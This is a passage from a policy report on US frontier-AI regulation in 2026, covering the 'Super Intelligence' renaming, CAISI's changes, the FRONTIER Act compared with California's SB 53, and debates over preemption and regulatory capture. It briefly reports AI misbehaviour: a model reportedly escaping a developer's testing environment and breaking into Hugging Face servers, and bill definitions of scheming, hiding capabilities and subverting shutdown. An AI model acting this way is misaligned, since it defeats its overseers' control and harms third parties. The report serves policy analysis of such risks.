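Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of the new term and assess whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. A definition limited to the most capable systems would create another federal rule for deciding which models count. The statutes keep the old term until Congress changes them. Meanwhile, the renaming spread through the executive branch. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Sputnik's *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026), which cites a Pentagon release.

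### Clayton's task force and the talks with China

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) quotes its purpose as ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The group has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities, so its report is due at the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

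Its reported charter is broader than that purpose suggests. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group will study biosecurity and threats to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply. It will also consider civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. The most important item is whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards.

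Such a duty would bring back something like the reporting rule that Biden's Commerce Department never finished, but for incidents instead of training plans. The "attempts" could be only those of users who trick a chatbot, which is misuse. If they also include attempts by models to circumvent their own controls, the duty would cover loss of control and overlap with the last kind of critical safety incident in SB 53. STL.News describes a more modest task, a review of existing ways to report incidents and the extent of the government's current powers.

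Clayton himself emphasized competition. "The risk of not being first is high," he told The Wall Street Journal. He has also said he expects rules for AI to come out of dialogue, and has pointed to how the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once chaired, manage risk. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* was more favorable, and described the task force as an admission that federal policy can't consist only of companies' promises.

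After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents with China, its rival in the AI race, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). According to a TechSpot headline, the two countries would warn each other about dangerous AI incidents.

A warning channel is useful for accidents, for systems that escape control, and for criminals or terrorists whom neither government supports. It is little use against an attack by the other side, since an attacker wouldn't send a warning. The channel therefore suggests that the administration sees a problem the June order left out, although this is much weaker evidence than an explicit definition would be. The channel is also the first of the administration's policies that treats China as a partner in limiting harm from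 AI. The Action Plan had treated China almost entirely as a rival.

### What happened to CAISI

CAISI was the natural office to run much of this, but it spent 2026 losing influence.

In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director. Transformer attributes his removal partly to hostility to Anthropic. Fall replaced him and resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also acting as the centre's director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

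June is the better date for the halt to published assessments. Transformer places the halt in that month and attributes it to the administration. ABC News mentions it in connection with August, when members of Congress began to ask why the reports had suddenly stopped. The two accounts are compatible because a gap in publications takes some weeks to notice.

CAISI continued testing. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, and Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. But OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's institute and none found by CAISI. This may be because the British institute has more resources, or because CAISI had less freedom to share its findings.

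News reports disagree about its money. ABC News gives $10 million a year, and Transformer about $15 million for 2026. The smaller figure is the annual appropriation from Congress. The larger one adds a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pot for improving government technology, spread over two years:

$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million.

The two accounts use different figures for the American centre's budget, but both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. The first puts the American budget at $10 million, one-eighth of Britain's, while the second puts Britain's at almost six times an American budget of $15 million. Relying on a loan makes the American centre less secure, because a loan runs out and must be returned. A bill in the House would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and write its role into law.

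The second renaming followed Trump's change of vocabulary. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Commerce probably made the change in the two weeks after Trump's order of 29 September, because a report about the center's staff, carried by the broadcaster CNA on 12 October, already used the new name. It keeps "Standards" and "Innovation", and the center's tasks didn't visibly change.

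The centre's move towards the White House matters more. CNA, citing The Information, reported that three senior CAISI officials would transfer there and report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with Commerce and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions.

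In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, so the details are less certain than the general direction. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could well happen. Nobody acted on the centre's tests in June, so it might benefit from working more closely with decision-makers, but the public would still not see the results.

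### Safety under other names, or security at the president's discretion

One way to understand the year is that safety policy returned once officials found acceptable language for it. Substantial evidence supports this reading. Government experts test models before release, external auditors are to check companies' controls, and the president has put his name to a sentence about alignment. An official from 2024 would recognize most of these activities. Several of the people are also the same, including Christiano, whose team has continued under three names and two presidents.

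A less comforting account is that a security policy has replaced the safety policy, and that it depends on what the president and his advisers want in a given week. The Blaze's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), an opinion article on a conservative site, describes the June order as a "security compact" between the government and a few developers, with secret criteria. It contrasts this with Biden's order, which also covered workers, civil rights and fraud. Tom's Hardware reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. That fear is reasonable given the treatment of Anthropic.

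Biden's system also involved discretion. It too rested on an executive order and voluntary agreements, and his AI Safety Institute couldn't stop a release either. But its standard was public. In 2024 anyone could read which abilities made a model dangerous and what the institute had found in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In late 2026 the threshold is classified, the testing framework is unpublished, and the assessments have stopped appearing. A company that thinks officials have treated it unfairly, or a citizen who thinks they have been too lenient, has no published standard to appeal to.

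The second account therefore better describes how the government decides, though the first is right about much of what worries it. The two differ most clearly over loss of control. Officials who think mainly about security can restrict who gets a model that helps foreign hackers. They have no comparable response when an American company's model breaks into someone else's servers during a test, and so far they have left that problem to the company.

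## Congress takes up the states' definition

By December 2026 Congress had not passed any law on catastrophic risk from AI, but members of both parties had introduced bills on it. The most detailed, the FRONTIER Act, bases its description of the danger largely on California's SB 53.

### Hawley and Blumenthal on loss of control

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 29 September 2025, the same month Newsom signed SB 53. The bill covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of its developer's revenue.

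The bill defines the danger through a list of "adverse AI incidents". These include foreign adversaries or terrorists using a system as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do. The list also includes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system does any of seven things, such as breaking its operators' rules, pursuing goals they didn't intend or subverting a shutdown mechanism.

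Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum level of harm. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify as a loss of control, but if the bill is read literally, a customer-service chatbot that discussed football against its operator's instructions would too. The list also includes a "significant erosion of civil liberties" but doesn't mention discrimination.

The Energy Department would run classified tests to estimate how likely such incidents are. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. A company that refused could not release its system and would be fined at least $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't require a system to pass, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that did badly on the tests.

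Within 360 days the department would also recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department's programme would propose options for managing it, and the bill lists nationalization as one. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Eight months after Trump revoked Biden's order, a Republican senator backed a much broader version of the order's loss of control framing. That version remains a proposal, which the Senate sent to its Commerce Committee.

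### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

House work on a federal standard began on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft also covered research funding, workforce training and fraud, but its rules for frontier models stayed close to state law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the main duties applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the casualty and damage thresholds were the same as California's. Large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months.

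*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the draft would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Two software and technology trade associations supported the draft, while Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the trade union federation AFL-CIO criticised its preemption clause. The co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

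A single bill might have had to go through eight committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The sponsors therefore split most of the draft into 11 bills and put the frontier safety provisions in a separate one. They introduced that bill on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with three sponsors from each party (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026).

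### The FRONTIER Act beside SB 53

The table compares SB 53 with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as the sponsors introduced it.

| Subject | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Companies with the main duties | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over three years |
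| Amount of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same |
| Weapons | "Expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon | Assistance "not publicly available" with a CBRN or cyber weapon |
| Cyberattack and other serious crimes | By a model without meaningful human oversight | Same |
| Control | Evading the control of the developer or user | Same |
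| Safety framework | Published and followed, with no minimum standard | Published and followed, with federal minimum requirements |
| Audit of compliance | None | Every year |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Always reportable |
| Stolen model weights | Reportable if the theft causes death or injury | Always reportable |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
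| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million per violation per day, for all frontier developers |

The definition sponsored by three House Republicans includes evasion of control, in nearly the same words as California's. The White House had left that danger out of both its March framework and its June order on frontier models.

The change to the weapons clause could matter for cyberattacks in which a person approves each step. SB 53 excludes these attacks, but the FRONTIER Act could cover one if the model had helped the attackers develop a "cyber weapon". The bill doesn't define that term, and a court might not apply it to an attack that used only ordinary hacking tools. "Not publicly available" is also ambiguous, since anyone can get help from a model that is on sale to the public. The drafters probably meant help that people can't find elsewhere, because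 a separate exclusion compares a model's output with sources "other than a foundation model".

The sponsors also dropped their June draft's $500 million threshold. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on development and earned $60 million over three years would now count as large, though California would treat it as small. A laboratory with no revenue would still be exempt from the main duties. A company that earned $600 million a year but spent $800 million on AI development over three years would count as large in California but not under the bill.

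Under the bill, Commerce officials could raise the compute and revenue thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. Anderljung and colleagues expected in 2023 that the compute threshold might need to fall as training methods improved. Congress would have to pass another law to cover a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold.

The reporting rules restore much of what California's legislators gave up in September 2025. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours, because a loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt. In a release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the sponsors, called an escape from a developer's testing environment that week "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But the incident may not explain the wording, because the June draft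 had already changed the states' definition of a critical safety incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

One part of SB 53 is missing altogether. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protections, although the June draft did.

### Licensed verifiers and emergency orders

The bill's main addition is "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), private bodies that the federal government would license to judge whether a developer's safety measures are good enough. California's SB 813 uses the same term, and Fathom, the source of that bill, welcomed the FRONTIER Act. Unlike the auditors in Illinois's law, IVOs would check whether a company's promises were adequate, which no state law requires.

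Only "very large" developers would need one, meaning companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

An organization seeking a licence would submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Once hired, the IVO would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it was responding to any recommendations, and the IVO would have seven more days to give an opinion on whether that response was sufficient. The assessments would cover both the models a company releases and those it uses only internally.

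The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The bill provides no formula, but a natural reading is

expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × harm if it happens.

Suppose a model has expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. A regulator with a fixed limit on the probability of disaster might well reject it. On this reading, the more useful a model is, the more danger its developer may accept, even if the people who benefit are not the ones at risk. The definition doesn't specify how to value deaths or whose estimate of the benefits counts.

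If an IVO found an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewals would require new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Neither Biden's order nor SB 53 gave officials a comparable power.

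The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to give written reasons, publish final orders and defend them in court if the developer sued. These safeguards were missing when the administration delayed GPT-5.6 without publishing any criteria. However, because the rule depends on the reason officials give, they might still lawfully impose an export control by citing foreign access to a model instead of an imminent catastrophe.

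Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology and proposes a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill holds IVOs accountable mostly through their licences. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, not carelessness, and would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

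### Section 9(b)

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws to AI companies, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

The sponsors intended the clause to cover existing state laws, though the word "new" might appear to spare them. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. So Congress would adopt the states' definition of catastrophic risk but displace most of the duties the states attached to it.

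The clause in Section 9(b) is narrower than the June draft, which would have preempted state laws on model development in general. According to Saxena, the June draft would also have covered a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. But it would have expired after three years, while Section 9(b) has no end date.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would turn the clause into "floor preemption", under which federal law displaces only weaker state laws. Ten days later she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the revision would also widen incident reporting and require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement (using AI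 systems to build newer ones, largely without people) and submit it to audits. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

The duties on self-improvement would extend the loss of control framing to an earlier stage. If models do most of the work of building their successors, a developer's staff have fewer chances to notice problems. In 2025, Lutnick left a related subject, the automation of AI development, out of CAISI's instructions.

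### Objections and the sponsors' replies

The timing of preemption worried some safety advocates more than its scope. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that Section 9(b) would take effect immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to build. The bill's text supports this objection, since developers would have a year after enactment to publish their first federal safety frameworks, and very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until at least a year after the first licence was issued. SB 53's duty to publish a framework is already in force, so it could lapse up to a year before the federal requirement replaced it.

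The group also feared that a clause written for catastrophic risk could override laws protecting patients and consumers. The concern seems reasonable for the incident-reporting part, which covers a "material failure of a safety mitigation" in any AI model from any developer. A state law requiring developers of diagnostic AI to report such failures could fall under that part, even if no catastrophe was possible.

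Its third objection was that developers would still decide whether to release a model that poses a serious threat. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power is an exception, but only when a catastrophe is imminent. Otherwise, an IVO could report that a developer's safeguards were inadequate and the developer could release the model anyway. The bill's list of punishable violations includes failing to hire an IVO or respond to its report, but not failing to follow its advice. The Under Secretary might be able to require corrective action by regulation.

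On 10 November, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed stricter rules for releasing AI models. Under their American AI Security Act, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency would review powerful models for serious cyber capabilities and the ability to help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency would have 30 days, and sometimes 60, to review a model before release, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations. This would give the pre-deployment testing framing more legal force than it has ever had, but MeriTalk doesn't mention loss of control among the subjects of review.

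The FRONTIER Act had some support among safety groups. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, had criticised the June draft but called the new bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. She cited its narrower preemption and auditing provisions.

State legislators objected mainly to losing their powers. In a letter of 16 June, 203 of them from 42 states warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" the draft's three-year freeze in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One signatory was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose 2026 bill used the 10^26 threshold and put its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year. In February the White House had told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed"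 to the bill, which then failed in the state Senate. White House opposition is therefore a serious obstacle to the states' approach, even where Republicans support it.

Industry groups want one set of rules. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, estimated in 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate is also poor evidence about the FRONTIER Act, because Section 9(b) is aimed at laws on catastrophic risk and would leave in place most of the laws that companies complain about. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but only two laws on catastrophic risk, California's and New York's, date from that year.

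A federal floor might leave companies with the same patchwork of state laws they have now. It would probably make little difference in the short run, because the July text requires at least as much as the state laws do on audits and incident deadlines. It would matter more for future laws, because states could respond to a new danger before Congress did.

The sponsors' main answer to the states is shared enforcement. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident and assessment reports and could sue developers for penalties. In a Q&A on the June draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued that this means "the federal government isn't a single point of failure", and that private verifiers can adapt faster than a regulator. Shared enforcement protects the public if federal officials are inactive, but it doesn't help if the federal rules are too weak, an objection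 that floor preemption answers better.

Obernolte responded to concerns about burdens on business by saying that the bill offers "clear rules of the road" and focuses on the largest developers, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

### A legal basis for CAISI

The June draft would have put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (since renamed CAISSI) in charge of oversight, established it in law and given it $300 million over three years. The FRONTIER Act gives oversight to the new Under Secretary and doesn't mention the center.

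A separate House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), would write the centre's role into law and double its funding to $20 million. The June draft's figure works out at $100 million a year, five times that and slightly more than the budget of Britain's institute. Under H.R. 9363 the centre would still be small, but a president or Commerce Secretary could no longer abolish it without going back to Congress.

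### The midterms and the end of the session

Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined package. The House Science Committee had approved the 11 other bills in July, but none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was still before the Energy and Commerce Committee. By the end of November Trahan was rewriting it, which made a vote before the end of the session unlikely. Bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 expire, and their sponsors must introduce them again.

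Democrats took control of the next Congress in the elections of 3 November, winning at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, as Lau and colleagues report. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments. Legislators there may want to pass their own frontier AI laws, but Section 9(b) in its July form would prevent them from doing so.

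Also in November, House members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its co-chairs were two Democrats and one Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, and more than two dozen members had joined. They plan to help write AI bills and to investigate why AI systems malfunction or are compromised. A caucus is an informal group that cannot pass bills, so its name is weak evidence that the framing has recovered. However, its interest in malfunctions fits loss of control better than misuse.

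Democrats could pass Trahan's version in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, they would need four Republicans. To override a Trump veto, they would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including up to 31 and 11 Republicans respectively. Obernolte's support therefore still matters. He had agreed to the states' definition of the danger but not to a federal floor.

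If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the states' definition would become part of a federal statute that no president could revoke. Passage would show that the definition could win national support, but it would not independently confirm that the definition is well formulated, because the drafters plainly worked from the state laws. If Section 9(b) stayed as introduced, the definition would also outlast most of the state duties that first gave it force.

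Defeat of the bill would be harder to interpret, because most critics object to preemption, the timetable or leaving release decisions with developers. Hardly any dispute that weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of control are the right dangers to list. If the bill failed because of preemption, the state laws would remain in force and their definition would still apply. A successful amendment to remove evasion of control from the list would be much stronger evidence against that framing's survival than the defeat of the whole bill.

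## Why some framings lasted

By December 2026, California's definition of catastrophic risk appeared in three state laws and a bipartisan House bill, and the White House had separately returned to parts of the same problem. Five explanations are plausible: drafters had a text to copy, large developers could accept the resulting laws, federal testers kept working, foreign governments already expected similar things of the same companies, and alarming events changed officials' minds. All five could be true, but they lead to different predictions.

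| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of a ready-made definition | The same people and wording recur from text to text | Precise definitions that failed anyway |
| Industry interest | Duties match what the largest developers already do, and those developers support them | Duties that those developers resisted |
| Institutional continuity | A framing lasts where an office has staff and tests for it | Survival where no such office exists |
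| Foreign rules | American texts follow foreign ones in date and content | Terms that came first or that foreign rules lack |
| Events | Officials act soon after an incident, on the kind of danger it revealed | Laws that came before the incident |

### A text to copy

The wording of the bills shows that legislators copied from one another, and the overlap in the bills' sponsors is further evidence. Outside groups can formally sponsor a bill in California. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* lists three sponsors for the bill Newsom vetoed: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The last two also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

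The lawyer Nathan Calvin connects several of the bills. He worked with Senator Wiener on SB 1047 while at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and then moved to Encode, according to Encode's *Nathan Calvin*. A speaker's biography from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, also titled *Nathan Calvin*, calls him "a central figure" behind SB 53 and mentions Encode's work on New York's RAISE Act. Such biographies tend to flatter, but the official lists of sponsors support the main point.

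Anthropic made the most explicit admission of copying. In October 2026 the company circulated a draft federal bill that would let the government seek to block a model over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote that the company had "pulled directly" from California law for the threshold, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

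Loss of control is the best test of whether copying mattered, because officials were least likely to think of it themselves. It appears in the texts based on California's: the amended RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft. White House staff left it out of the March 2026 framework and the June 2026 order, which they wrote from scratch. Some cases don't fit this pattern. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote a much broader version of their own, and Lutnick's staff dropped the subject in 2025 although they were apparently working from a Biden text that included it.

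Reuse also can't explain why SB 53 became law when SB 1047 had not. The two bills had the same author, two of the same sponsors and similar lists of dangers, and they went to the same governor. They differed most in what they required companies to do.

### Industry interest and the charge of regulatory capture

SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which the largest developers were already doing voluntarily. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September because the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many of its competitors already followed. Three days earlier, amendments had removed the audit requirement and raised the revenue threshold. Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the Assembly committee's list of registered supporters.

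On 14 October David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a regulated company gets the rules or the regulator to serve its own interests. Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

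The economic argument behind this charge is about fixed costs. *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that established firms with large legal departments can handle a complicated set of state laws that would shut out startups with little capital. Suppose an annual audit costs $5 million. That is 1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.01 per cent for one earning $50 billion.

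Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after the attack, Anthropic's chief executive replied at more length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million and that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers. He also said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption.

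The exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 would crush startups. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, so the exemption did not spare it. But Amodei's reply also confirms that a regulated company helped decide who the law would cover. Chayes, Cuéllar and their colleagues had advised the state against thresholds based on a developer's size, and on this point the final law is closer to Anthropic's position than to theirs. Anthropic later hired Cuéllar as its chief global affairs officer. The report he co-led had recommended against the rule Anthropic wanted, which is a reason to doubt that his move is evidence of capture.

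The dispute resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei replied in a long post that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks then called any regulatory agency for AI a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for testing that would handicap the United States against China. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, mostly sided with Amodei. He conceded that large restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow, but noted that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

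In September, after Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" without waiting for the government. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post. He argued that lawsuits over defective products and customers' dislike of unpredictable models already gave the companies enough reason to be careful. Amodei wanted to place METR, a nonprofit that tests models, inside the companies, but Sacks denied that it was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff.

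Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, develops this into a stronger argument than the one about startups. It points out that Amodei's essay asked for transparency and audits but did not mention product liability. Liability grows with the damage a model does, while an audit costs about the same regardless. A company worried about very large claims would therefore prefer audits. The column adds that two Anthropic investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also fund much of the AI safety movement.

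The overlap in funding extends to the press. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by Moskovitz, is the primary funder of Transformer, which has supplied much of the public account of CAISI's troubles. But both donors supported work on AI risk before Anthropic existed, so they may have invested in it because of their beliefs. People in the movement also attacked Anthropic's October draft. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz accused the company's policy team of putting business interests ahead of safety.

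That draft is more useful evidence about industry interest than anything Sacks cited. It would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. It would also make the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a dangerous model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary do so directly. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though he acknowledged that someone who took safety seriously might not trust the executive branch with emergency powers. Anthropic had particular reason for distrust because the administration had forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June. Cimino responded that the draft covered only part of what Anthropic wanted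 and that the company would revise its language on preemption.

Industry interest therefore explains much of the remedies and the high thresholds, but much less of the list of dangers. The industry was also less united than this explanation implies. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53, and three other trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. Sacks himself did not reject the definition. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a strongly partisan Freedom Bunker article, reports that in May 2025 he called AI growing "beyond our control" one of several "legitimate things to worry about", though he thought companies were exaggerating the risk. It also quotes his fear that a company might train a superintelligence to feel free to reject human instructions, a form of loss of control for which the developer would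 be to blame.

### Continuity inside and outside government

CAISI kept testing models with many of the methods it had used under Biden, so federal staff continued to work within the misuse framing. Two people familiar with the office told Transformer that its testing and research had carried on as before. When the White House wanted closer scrutiny of new models in 2026, officials could expand existing agreements.

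Earlier testing may also help explain which framings lasted. Lutnick kept biology and cyberattacks, which the AI Safety Institute had tested under Biden, and dropped civil rights, which it had not tested. This is only suggestive, because the administration had other reasons to dislike the civil rights work. Loss of control fits less well, because Lutnick left out autonomy even though both of the institute's published evaluations had covered software and AI development, which bear on whether a model could work autonomously.

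Some of the continuity was outside the government. By May 2025 Anthropic had hired Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's first director, and Tarun Chhabra, another Biden official. Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to Biden, was advising the company. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*, reports that White House officials complained about these hires while Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium on state AI laws. A president can remove officials, but they may then work against his policies from a private company. But Anthropic also employed Republicans, and Albergotti offers no evidence that Kelly or Chhabra took part in the lobbying.

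Continuity at CAISI explains little about the decisions of 2026. According to Politico, as relayed by Transformer, the officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos included two cabinet secretaries and the cyber director. The list did not include Chris Fall, who ran CAISI. Fall met Anthropic for technical talks the following Monday. Continuity at a federal office also can't explain why California, New York and Illinois kept loss of control in their laws after it had dropped out of CAISI's instructions.

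### Seoul and Brussels

The companies that SB 53 covers had already made similar promises abroad. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025, with thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its thresholds and follow its own framework, but it doesn't require the framework to include that last promise.

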